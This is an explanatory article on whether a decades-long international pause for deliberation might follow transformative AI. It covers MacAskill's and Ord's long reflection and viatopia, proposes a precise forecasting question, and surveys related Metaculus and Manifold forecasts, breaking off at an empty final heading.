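# Will transformative AI be followed by a worldwide pause for deliberation? Forecasts, base rates and indicators

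## What is a post-AGI deliberation pause, and who proposed it?

A post-AGI deliberation pause is a hypothetical period, after the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), in which the world's main powers would hold back from certain irreversible steps while people worked out what sort of future they wanted. The usual examples are settling space, fixing a permanent world order and redesigning human or artificial minds. The idea comes from the "long reflection", a proposal that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at the University of Oxford, presented publicly between 2018 and 2020. They had in mind a period of at least centuries, and MacAskill once spoke of a million years, whereas a deliberation pause needs to last only twenty years.

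Most public debate about pausing AI concerns halting development for the sake of safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes one such pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, while people kept the safe applications they already have. This kind of pause ends when the people in charge judge the technology safe. A deliberation pause would start at roughly that point, when AI works as intended but people still have to decide what to do with it.

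A person can favour a deliberation pause after AGI while doubting calls to pause AI development. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded by the careers charity 80,000 Hours on 6 February 2026, MacAskill said that the advocacy he had seen for pausing AI development seemed counterproductive to him. But he agreed that governments should prepare the means to stop later, for instance by tracking how much computing power exists.

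### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and "the transition" is the period when it arrives. For example, AI would qualify if it eliminated whole trades and drew people into new cities, as mills and railways did.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant but can't do the rest of an accountant's job. An AGI could do the whole job, and a lawyer's as well. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. It would outperform experts in physics, law and diplomacy by the sort of margin that chess programs already have over grandmasters.

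Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become nearly impossible to change. The QWERTY keyboard is a mild example. Few designers starting afresh would choose its layout, but typists have learnt it and manufacturers build for those typists, so nobody gains by switching alone.

The case for waiting is that AI could produce lock-in that is much harder to undo. MacAskill, now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the danger in its *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). The Sun puts out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that got to the solar system's resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent one without fighting anybody. Almost everything that anyone will ever use lies beyond the solar system, so how people first divide it could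 shape the future for a very long time. He also thinks people could use AGI to make commitments binding indefinitely, which no constitution has done. He told 80,000 Hours that people might one day modify their own minds so that they never consider a rival view.

A kitchen renovation can illustrate three terms that forecasters use. Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready in six weeks. The ten kitchens its neighbours recently put in are the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. If three of the ten were ready in six weeks, the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in the reference class, is 30%. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. If the tiles came early for four of the neighbours, including all three whose kitchens were ready in six weeks, then the chance of a kitchen being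 ready in six weeks, given early tiles, is three in four.

Any forecast of a deliberation pause is conditional in this way, since a pause can only follow a transition that leaves people with choices to make. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that humanity comes through the transition with its future still open, and a 10% chance of a pause if it does. The chance of both is 6%. Two forecasters who give 10% and 6% may therefore agree completely, because only the first is assuming a good transition.

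### The long reflection, 2018 to 2020

MacAskill set out the idea in two 2018 interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces at length because so little else about it was public. In the first, with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in January, MacAskill said that Aristotle was clever and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. People today probably hold beliefs that are as bad and feel as obvious. If so, it makes sense to keep options open and learn more about morality before committing the whole future to anyone's present opinions.

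He then described a state of the world to aim for. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and would have far more technology and intelligence than it has now. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is of value, without moving to the stars or building civilisation around one particular plan. They would avoid committing even to a method of moral inquiry. They could still make improvements that look good on any view, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more free time and more cooperation. He allowed that the debate might end without an answer, in which case different parts of civilisation could pursue different values.

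MacAskill argued that people who disagree about the purpose of civilisation might all accept a period of reflection, and so they could coordinate on it. Each party would then have a reason to prefer waiting to losing, though this reason is much weaker for a party that expects to win.

When MacAskill talked to Lucas Perry on the *AI Alignment Podcast* in September 2018, he had lengthened the period to "a million years or something". He was also firmer about the part AI should play. He said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even for someone who, like him, has sympathy for the view that there are moral facts. AI systems should do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people should keep the judgement or hand it over gradually across a very long time. Perry said he wanted to discuss whether any of this was likely, "given race dynamics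 and that human beings are kind of crazy", and MacAskill went on to discuss how the process might be designed. He suggested an alternative that hardly needs a pause, which was to divide the universe among the ten billion people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. He thought the result would be pretty good, though many owners might miss the right answer if there is one.

MacAskill chose both lengths by comparing them with the time ahead, not by estimating how long moral philosophy takes. In January he likened tens of thousands of years to the few minutes that anyone should spend thinking before choosing a career. In September he noted that the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, of which a million years is between 0.1% and 0.2%. The figure rose as much as a hundredfold in eight months while the argument stayed the same, so the figure is unreliable.

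Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which MacAskill had helped to found, included the idea in their 2019 research agenda and suggested a length of "perhaps tens of thousands of years". They asked two questions about what people should do: whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and if so, how to implement one.

Ord gave the proposal its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), as the second of three stages. According to the EA (effective altruism) Forum Wiki's entry *Long reflection*, the first stage is existential security, in which humanity drastically reduces existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin. The long reflection comes next and takes "centuries (or more)". In the last stage humanity achieves its potential. A forecast of the pause therefore has to consider whether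 humanity will reach existential security first. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson make the best-known criticism of this order, objecting that reaching security would itself involve making many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection is supposed to postpone.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, put the pause before AGI. His 2019 essay on the difficulty of philosophy mentions "thousands or millions of years", and in an online discussion he described a long period in which humanity could build AGI but deliberately holds off, either to understand its values better or to perfect the technology's safety. He worried that an upheaval like China's Cultural Revolution might break out during this period and that people would then build AGI unwisely. He doubted that such a period would ever happen, but thought it might be worth pushing for anyway because the more direct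 routes to safe AGI looked so poor to him. Because it would come before AGI, Dai's pause would count as a deliberation pause only if lesser AI had already transformed the world.

### Viatopia and the convention

By 2024, some of the people closest to the idea no longer thought of the long reflection as a period with a beginning and an end. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on the long-term future, wrote that spring that he avoided the term because it was not obvious that reflection is "a distinct phase". He thought it might continue into the deep future as new and perhaps local questions come up. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes the remark and finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding into space before the reflection ends. Aldred also lists newer names for much the same topic, including "reflective governance" and "grand challenges".

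This may be an improvement ethically, but it makes forecasting harder. Nobody can say what year an activity began if it has no clear start or end. And if people can reflect while settling space, then space settlement, which would otherwise be the most visible sign that a pause had failed, no longer shows that it has.

MacAskill (2025) describes a similar concept, viatopia, in *Better Futures*. Viatopia is a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions through thoughtful processes. He mentions the long reflection in a footnote as one proposal for what viatopia might look like.

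He developed the concept in Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (7 January 2026). The name means "by way of this place", and he compares the idea to travellers lost in the wilderness who do not know where they should go but know they should get to higher ground. He contrasts it with two alternatives. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim directly for it, but later generations have found most of their designs appalling. "Protopians", a word he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives them no way to rank problems when many arrive at once.

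The notes to the newsletter edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. For example, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90% of the best feasible one, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the best feasible outcome, so it qualifies. If the chance were 50%, the expected value would be 45% and the society would not qualify.

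The definition of viatopia doesn't mention time. MacAskill says in the same notes that it would be unwise to assume viatopia lasts long, since the reflection might need little calendar time with superintelligent help. He also told 80,000 Hours that the most promising route to a near-best future is compromise, in which groups with different values trade with one another. One group might look after the Earth and its neighbourhood while another did as it liked in distant star systems. This is close to the divided universe of 2018, and it depends more on a wide spread of power at the start than on a long wait. A world could therefore reach viatopia without any pause, so the two need separate probability estimates.

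MacAskill still favors delay, but he now proposes it for particular decisions. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests restrictions on claiming space resources that would take effect only once a set condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them, for example after twenty years or after computers have done a fixed amount of work. MacAskill notes that Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after nineteen years. His modern example is Intelsat, the multilateral satellite project, which started under interim agreements. Its founders began negotiating permanent ones after five years and had them in force four years later. The temporary start helped bring in countries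 besides the United States.

MacAskill has also sketched a shorter and more literal pause, in a note on a global convention that his Forethought page dates to 26 January 2026. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once an expert panel declared that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, was beginning. Countries that verifiably stopped too could send delegates to a convention, which would spend the month drafting treaties on matters such as space resources, new weapons and the rights of digital minds. The delegates could extend the month, or agree to delay particular steps, such as claims on space, for much longer. MacAskill published the note as work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue this line of research.

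That February, Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that viatopia resembles a constitutional convention, where people founding a country can agree on a procedure before they agree on the laws. MacAskill called it a great analogy. He recalled that about forty Americans had debated for three months in the late eighteenth century, and he admired them for locking in a method that left a great deal open to change.

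A deliberation pause could plausibly start as a convention that keeps extending itself, because nobody has to commit to decades at the outset. But delegates must keep voting to extend it. If they renew it for a year at a time and each renewal independently has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of twenty renewals in a row is about 12% (0.9^20). If each renewal has a 97% chance, it is about 54%.

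### Why a few decades

A forecast covering ten thousand years is of little use, because nobody making predictions now could learn whether it was right. There is also no precedent to compare it with, since writing is only about five thousand years old. Bans, treaties and constitutions have lasted for decades, so a researcher can count how many reached their twentieth year.

A longer pause also needs a lower risk of ending each year to have the same chance of lasting its full length. A pause's hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that it ends during a given year if it was still in place when the year began. If we assume for simplicity that *h* is constant, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *n*. Setting this to one half gives the highest hazard rate at which the pause has at least an even chance of lasting *n* years.

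| Proposal | Length named | Highest yearly chance of ending, for even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation pause | at least 20 years | 1 in 29 |
| Ord, 2020 | centuries (or more) | 1 in 290 |
| Dai, 2019 | thousands or millions of years | 1 in 2,900 |
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years | 1 in 14,400 |
| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | perhaps tens of thousands of years | 1 in 28,900 |
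| MacAskill, September 2018 | perhaps a million years | 1 in 1.4 million |

The calculation uses the low end of each author's timescale, with 200 years for "centuries", 2,000 for "thousands" and 20,000 for "tens of thousands". Real hazard rates change over time, since a pause might become habitual after its first decade, or resentment of it might build up. But no plausible adjustment makes the rates in the lower rows testable against historical evidence, whereas records of past agreements can confirm or rule out a risk of 1 in 29 a year.

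We lose little by asking about the short version first. A ten-thousand-year reflection must last at least twenty years, so after any given transition the long version cannot be more probable than the short one. If the evidence supports a 5% probability for a twenty-year pause, then MacAskill's ten-thousand-year reflection and Ord's centuries-long one each have a probability of at most 5%.

However, under this threshold, a world that thought hard for five years with superintelligent help and then settled space by general consent would not count as having had a deliberation pause. MacAskill might well call such a world a viatopia.

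## What exactly would have to happen for the forecast to come true?

A forecaster has to settle more than the twenty-year minimum. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, tries to word its questions so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. This is hard even for forecasts covering a few months. An early forecasting tournament asked whether China would have a violent confrontation with a neighbour in the South China Sea. The organisers were interested in military aggression, but the answer ended up depending on a Chinese fisherman who stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

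Under the working definition, the world's main powers must refrain from named irreversible steps for at least twenty years after the transition so that they can decide what to do. A question writer must specify seven details before anyone can judge whether this has happened, and the table gives a loose and a strict wording for each. The chances in the first row come from a survey, and the others are illustrations based on invented inputs, which are explained below.

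| Part | Loose wording | Strict wording | Chance of meeting it, loose and strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | AI matters at least as much as electricity | AI matters at least as much as agriculture | 70% and 35% (by 2040) |
| Steps held back | At least one of space settlement, a permanent world order and redesigned minds | All three | 49% and 0.8% |
| Coverage | Nine of the ten largest holders of AI computing power | All ten | 74% and 35% |
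| Duration | 20 years | 50 years | 54% and 22% |
| Purpose | A founding document mentions reflection | A standing body also works on it throughout | 90% and 37% |
| Exceptions | Small or reversible steps allowed | None | 82% and 12% |
| Who decides | Five of nine judges | Six of nine judges | 73% and 48% |

If we multiply only the chances for steps, coverage and duration, we get about 20% with the loose wordings and about 0.06% with the strict ones. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still give answers that differ by a factor of more than 300.

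### Choosing the wording

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked a panel of specialists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Transformative AI has to match the industrial revolution, which was bigger than electricity alone and arguably smaller than agriculture, so the threshold lies between the table's two wordings.

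A loose definition of transformative AI makes the clock more likely to start, but it may make a pause less likely afterwards. If the clock starts when AI is only as important as electricity, governments may not yet see a reason to pause.

The forecast could instead start from the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and put the date at 2050 if they do. *Transformative AI Date*, a Metaculus question by will_aldred and Barnett (2023), had a forecast of May 2040 in February 2026. The two dates are about a decade apart, but the forecasters differ as well as the definitions, so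 the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

A checklist of tests for AGI can be too strict or too lenient. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition requires robotic skills, which an AI could lack while doing most remote jobs, but leaves out the ability to pursue long projects. Leaving AGI undefined is worse. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, one question counts time from the first month in which more users say AGI exists than say it doesn't. The poll doesn't define AGI, and a third of respondents already thought a weak form existed when the question opened.

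Changes to minds are the hardest to define of the steps a pause would hold back. The EA Forum Wiki counts cognitive enhancement as an irreversible decision, but MacAskill's original proposal allowed people to make themselves more intelligent. A ban on all enhancement would therefore rule out what he proposed. It makes more sense to forbid only changes that make a mind's values permanent.

The figures for steps assume that each has a 20% chance of being suspended, independently of the others. In reality, a treaty on one would probably make treaties on the others more likely, which would narrow the gap between the 49% chance that at least one is suspended and the 0.8% chance that all three are. A reasonable middle course is to require space plus at least one of the other two, which gives about 7%. Space has to be included because a country that had already taken the solar system's resources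 could ignore whatever everyone else decided.

The coverage figures assume ten large holders of computing power, each with a 90% chance of joining. All ten join 35% of the time, and at least nine join 74% of the time. Allowing one holdout is realistic but risky, because that holdout might settle space alone. To address this, the forecast question can count the pause as over if anyone takes a forbidden step.

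The duration figures assume a constant 3% chance each year that the pause ends. We also assume that 90% of founding documents would mention reflection as a purpose, since it is easy to add a sentence to a preamble. A standing body is harder to keep. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each of four five-yearly budget rounds, only 37% of pauses would have both a founding document that mentions reflection and a body that survives all four rounds.

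Exceptions have one of the largest effects in the table. If none are allowed, a single research hut on Mars would end the pause. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody does something equally minor, 12% of pauses last 20 years. If only large steps count, and the yearly chance of one is 1%, 82% last that long. Some exceptions may also be necessary for safety, if Stocker and Hanson are right that reaching existential security requires irreversible decisions.

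### Who decides

Some question writers decide the outcome themselves. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* runs until 2300 and resolves by its author's judgement, although the author will presumably be dead by then. Others group vague futures into a fixed list of outcomes. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) offers five, from "AI-Fizzle" to "Paperclipalypse", and closes at the end of 2049. Forecasters must divide 100% among the five, so they can't give a high probability to every outcome that sounds plausible.

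Lists of scenarios need an option for people who expect little to happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest 2030 scenario in an earlier survey was AGI or close to it. That survey also asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. An answer of 30% means the respondent expects three in ten panelists to choose that scenario, not that the respondent gives it a 30% chance of happening.

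A panel is the best way to judge whether a deliberation pause has happened, because someone has to assess the purpose of a pause as well as count treaties. The panel needs protection from the people whose conduct it judges. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once AGI arrived. The two companies reportedly first defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would decide whether AGI had arrived. Six months later, in April 2026, they announced that payments would no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies, which would also end the panel's role.

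AI systems might make more durable judges. *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* suggests that standardised AI processes could resolve subjective questions. But FutureSearch, which tests AI systems as forecasters, found that they struggle to prove that something did not happen, which is most of what confirming a pause would require. For now, it seems safer to have AI systems collect evidence and let people vote.

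The result also depends on how many votes are required. If each of nine judges independently has a 60% chance of calling a borderline case a pause, at least five will do so 73% of the time, and at least six 48% of the time. The question below requires six votes so that a pause nobody is sure about resolves "no".

### The full question

*If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2099, will the world's main powers begin a deliberation pause within five years of its arrival and keep it for at least twenty years?*

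The question resolves "yes" if at least six of nine judges find that all of the following are true:

1. AI has changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The judges vote on this every January, and the first vote that passes sets the arrival date.
2. Within five years after that date, the parties publicly suspend large-scale settlement and resource extraction beyond Earth. They also suspend at least one of two other steps: founding a world political order that nobody can lawfully amend or leave, and altering human or artificial minds in ways that permanently fix what they value.
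3. For each suspended step, at least one party could take it within ten years if it tried.
4. The parties include at least two governments that are independent of each other. Together with the companies under their laws, they control at least 90% of the world's AI computing power.
5. The suspension lasts for twenty consecutive years. During that time nobody anywhere, whether a party or not, takes a suspended step.
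6. Within a year of starting, the parties declare that they are waiting so that people can decide what to do with the long-term future. A standing body works on this throughout and reports at least every five years. People keep the power to reject its conclusions, and the parties keep a lawful way to end the suspension.

The parties may still launch satellites and research probes, defend Earth from asteroids, and keep up to 1,000 people in space, along with industry worth up to 1% of Earth's economy. They may treat illness and improve minds in ways that people can reverse. They may also sign safety treaties that states can amend or leave.

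Three scientific academies on different continents each appoint three judges before the arrival date and replace any who die or resign. No judge may work for a government or an AI company. The question is void if transformative AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2099, if extinction or an AI takeover removes the choice before a pause begins, or if no judges remain. Otherwise, it resolves "no" as soon as the judges find that a condition has failed.

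### Hard cases

A safety pause could last for decades. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Manifold's *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween* (2025) reproduces, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Scientists might agree after ten years and the public only after another thirty. The question would still resolve "no" if the parties had only restricted AI research, because none of the listed steps would be on hold. If they added those steps and declared a wider purpose within five years of the arrival date, the twenty years would run from then. A change of purpose in the twelfth year would come too late, even if decades of deliberation followed. The deadline will therefore exclude some real pauses, but without it the question might never resolve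 "no".

A halt just before AGI usually leaves the question open. *Deconfusing Pauses* describes a moratorium in which states, probably the great powers, ban further development towards superintelligence outright. If AI had not yet transformed the world, the period in which a pause counts would not have begun, and a moratorium that lasted to the end of the century would void the question. If lesser AI had already transformed the world, the moratorium could still qualify if the same governments suspended the listed steps.

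If a war leaves the world stagnant, the forecast resolves "no". The third condition fails because nobody would be settling space only for lack of the ability. For a "yes", the parties would also have to issue a declaration and fund a body to think about the distant future, which governments rebuilding their ports and power stations seem unlikely to do.

A permanent ban also resolves "no", because the parties must keep a lawful way to end the suspension. Forbidding space settlement forever, for example, makes the decision that a pause is meant to leave open. A ban with no end date can count if the parties can lift it by an ordinary procedure and keep discussing whether to do so.

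A freeze imposed by one government would not count, because the question requires at least two independent governments. *Deconfusing Pauses* raises the possibility that the United States could establish a moratorium by itself. If it forced everyone else to comply, the world might look exactly like one in a deliberation pause. The question excludes this case because a power that can stop everyone else has arguably fixed the world order already. But a forecaster who expects one country to dominate after AGI should estimate its probability separately, since it could be the most likely way for such a freeze to happen.

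AI systems could do the deliberating. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers spend a long time on ethics before anyone takes over space. This would count towards the forecast as long as people can reject the philosophers' recommendations, even if people contribute little to the arguments. It wouldn't count if governments promise in advance to obey, because that promise would be one of the irreversible steps.

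A pause on space settlement alone would resolve the forecast as "no", although it would achieve much of what MacAskill wants. The delays to resource extraction and settlement discussed in his Forethought essay would meet only half of the second condition. On the invented figures above, a space-only pause has a 20% chance, compared with 7% for a pause on space plus one other step. Forecasters should watch this near miss most closely and have a separate question for it.

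### Waiting for an answer

The earliest possible "yes" comes twenty years after transformative AI arrives. If we use the expert panel's median year for AGI, 2050, as a rough estimate of the arrival date, that means 2070, or 2075 if governments take all five years allowed to get started. A "no" could come by 2055. The only possible outcome on record in 2060 would therefore be "no", so scoring forecasters then would favor the most pessimistic ones whether or not they were right.

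*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes the general problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and it recommends a portfolio of questions. For a deliberation pause, we can ask three interim questions, all dated from the arrival of transformative AI:

- After 1 year, have at least two of the three governments with the most AI computing power publicly agreed to suspend any of the listed steps, even temporarily?
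- After 5 years, is a suspension in force that meets every condition except the twenty years?
- After 10 years, is that suspension still in force without a breach, and has the standing body published a report?

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a qualifying pause, which would start exactly at the five-year mark and then have a 3% chance of ending each year. The chance of a final "yes" is then 5.4%. Suppose also that the one-year question resolves "yes" in 80% of the worlds where a pause later starts and in 20% of the others. A "yes" after one year then raises the forecast to about 17%, and a "no" lowers it to 1.5%. A "yes" after five years raises it to 54%, and a "yes" after ten years raises it to 63%. The five-year question therefore resolves most of the uncertainty, and a forecaster who gets it right has shown most of the skill that the full question tests.

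None of these helps before transformative AI arrives. Until then, forecasters can predict later forecasts. Metaculus (2018) opened a question on whether it will itself predict that AI continues to pose a global catastrophic risk by 2040. Similarly, someone could ask in 2027 what probability a panel will assign in 2032 to a deliberation pause. That question would resolve in five years, though a forecaster could do well on it just by guessing which mistakes the panel will make.

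### When AI thinks faster than people

Twenty calendar years may also be the wrong measure of deliberation, because reflection could be quick once AI can automate intellectual work. *For A Deep Reflection* and MacAskill both make this point. If AI systems did the work of moral philosophers a hundred times faster, they would do twenty years of it in 73 days.

But much of deliberation can't happen that fast. People have to read the arguments, change their minds, hold elections and learn whether their rivals keep promises. Some opinions change only as one generation replaces another, which takes longer than twenty years. So there is still a case for counting calendar years when people are supposed to do the deliberating themselves.

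A pause of a set number of years would also be harder to keep if AI sped up change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discussed the prospect of a century's worth of change in a decade. At that rate, a twenty-year pause would have to survive two hundred years' worth of new inventions and shifts in power. If the 3% risk of the pause ending applied to each year's worth of change instead of each calendar year, its chance of lasting the full twenty years would fall from 54% to about 0.2%.

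The full question keeps the twenty calendar years because judges can measure elapsed time more easily than the amount of thinking done. A companion question can cover faster deliberation: will a suspension that meets every other condition end early because the parties have received the standing body's report and agreed on what to do next? Forecasters who expect superintelligent advisers to be useful should raise their probability for this outcome and take some of the increase from their estimate for the full twenty years.

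## Has anyone forecast this, and how far can forecasts over decades be trusted?

No public forecast appears to cover a deliberation pause lasting twenty years. The closest is a Metaculus question on whether a "long reflection" will be under way five years after AGI. In November 2025 it was listed with a 5% probability from 31 forecasters, alongside a related question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* Both belong to a series of 33 questions, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes unless stated otherwise that AGI does not cause human extinction.

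A reflection under way in year five may end before year twenty, so the 3% yearly chance of ending assumed earlier lowers the forecast from 5% to 2.7%. That may be too high, because people can understand "long reflection" loosely. Someone who thinks of it as Cotton-Barratt does, as an activity with no clear beginning, could answer "yes" while companies were mining asteroids. But 2.7% could also be too low, because the Metaculus question counts from AGI, which could arrive years before AI transforms the world. Governments would then have less time to act than the full question allows.

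The closest markets on Manifold are about halts for safety. In its June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI will arrive, what might block it before 2040 and how AI will affect the United States over twenty years, but not whether a pause would follow AGI.

### Forecasts about parts of the problem

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) stood at 50% in October 2024, with 54 forecasters. By November 2025 it had dropped to 33%, with only five more forecasters.

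A forecaster can't simply subtract this 33% from the chance of a pause, even though the full question requires at least two independent governments. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "singleton", also applied it to a democratic world government, and even to a set of global rules strong enough to enforce themselves, so a strictly enforced pause might be a singleton too. A forecaster would need to know what kind of singleton people had in mind before using the number.

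The forecast for Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* was much lower, at 6% from 145 forecasters in December 2024. Some of them may expect a dominant country or company that leaves other governments in place. A pause doesn't need a world government, so it could be more likely than 6%. But the low forecast suggests that a pause would have to come from an agreement between states.

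The most relevant kind of agreement is a treaty between the United States and China limiting AGI. In June 2026, about 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign one before 2030. Weaker treaties look more likely. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and in July 2025 its forecast was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040.

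Six months earlier, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave 35%, 59% and 71% for the same years. It counts a treaty once both countries sign it, whereas a country usually becomes a party only by ratifying. This difference can matter, since both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it. Still, the gap of 31 percentage points by 2040 seems too large to come from the wording alone, and only 19 people made the higher forecast.

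A treaty that only monitors AI development could help a later pause by giving governments inspectors and some practice at checking on each other, but it would leave countries free to race to settle the solar system.

Forecasts of safety pauses are even less direct evidence. In June 2025, the 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) put the chance that one of the three companies would halt all training runs above a certain size before 2026 at 2.5%. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of a US-China agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 at 6%, but the market had only about ten traders.

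In July 2025, traders on another small Manifold market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, gave 15% to an effective international moratorium, 42% to an "AI winter" (a long slump in AI progress) and 30% to benign superintelligence. The market's premise is that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, which probably attracts traders who agree. A deliberation pause would most naturally follow benign superintelligence, but the market doesn't cover what people would do next.

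In 2026, the median forecast among 357 Metaculus forecasters was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after a weak form of AGI. That is less than half of the five years within which a qualifying pause must begin, if those years are counted from weak AGI. A shorter gap gives governments less time to negotiate and makes it easier for the leader to stay ahead, though superintelligent advisers might help the parties reach a deal.

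These forecasts don't fit together well. The same Metaculus page put weak AGI in September 2027 and the first fully general system in November 2030. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first fully general system. Medians needn't add up exactly, and Metaculus' test for a fully general system includes robotics, but the three numbers are still too inconsistent to plan around together.

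Metaculus forecasters also expect fairly modest economic growth after AGI. The median of 35 forecasts was that the world economy would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, a rate that would double it about every ten years. Forecasters put the chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind by then at 4.5%. If they are right, some of the steps that a pause would suspend may still be impossible after five years, and governments may see little reason to suspend them.

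Philosophy may not be much easier after AGI. In November 2025, will_aldred's question on whether AI philosophical competence will be solved five years after AGI stood at 11%, with 44 forecasters. If it remained unsolved, the case for waiting would be stronger, but people would also have to wait longer for answers.

### What individuals think

Some people have offered opinions, but none gives a probability for a deliberation pause as defined here. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the most detailed numbers. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts about a 40% chance on the United States and China agreeing to a well-designed AI pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks a good pause could give people 20 to 50 more years.

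He is describing a safety pause, though it is long enough to be a deliberation pause. The two countries would monitor each other's data centres and slow AI training so that researchers could test each generation of systems.

Alexander's 40% is compatible with Metaculus' 5% for a treaty before 2030, because he allows much more time. His median date for AGI is 2034, and his median gap between AGI and the point of no return is ten years. He gives only a 15% chance that negotiations would succeed if the United States approached China today. Much of his optimism therefore depends on a frightening accident or a change of government.

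He also estimates that during a thirty-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. He calls these numbers invented, but they are useful for comparison. If the risks are independent, they combine to about 14% over thirty years, or 0.5% a year. At that rate, humanity would destroy itself in about one in ten twenty-year pauses, even if every party kept its promises.

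MacAskill has discussed how hard it would be to find time for deliberation. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening within a decade. At that pace, the Manhattan Project would take three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the real crisis, thought they would probably have acted more aggressively if they'd had 24 hours to decide instead of thirteen days.

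MacAskill expects companies to adopt AI advice faster than governments, which have to worry about privacy, procurement and legitimacy. If so, AI would speed up the companies that need restraining more than the governments that would restrain them. He recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, which isn't the same as predicting that it will be slowed, and he fears that people won't have enough time to think things through.

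In a 2019 online conversation, Wei Dai and the person he was talking to both doubted that a long reflection would ever happen, though neither gave a numerical estimate. Dai also feared that new technologies introduced during the reflection could stop upheavals like the Cultural Revolution from fading as they had in the past. That would make a pause less useful even if it lasted.

### The record over decades

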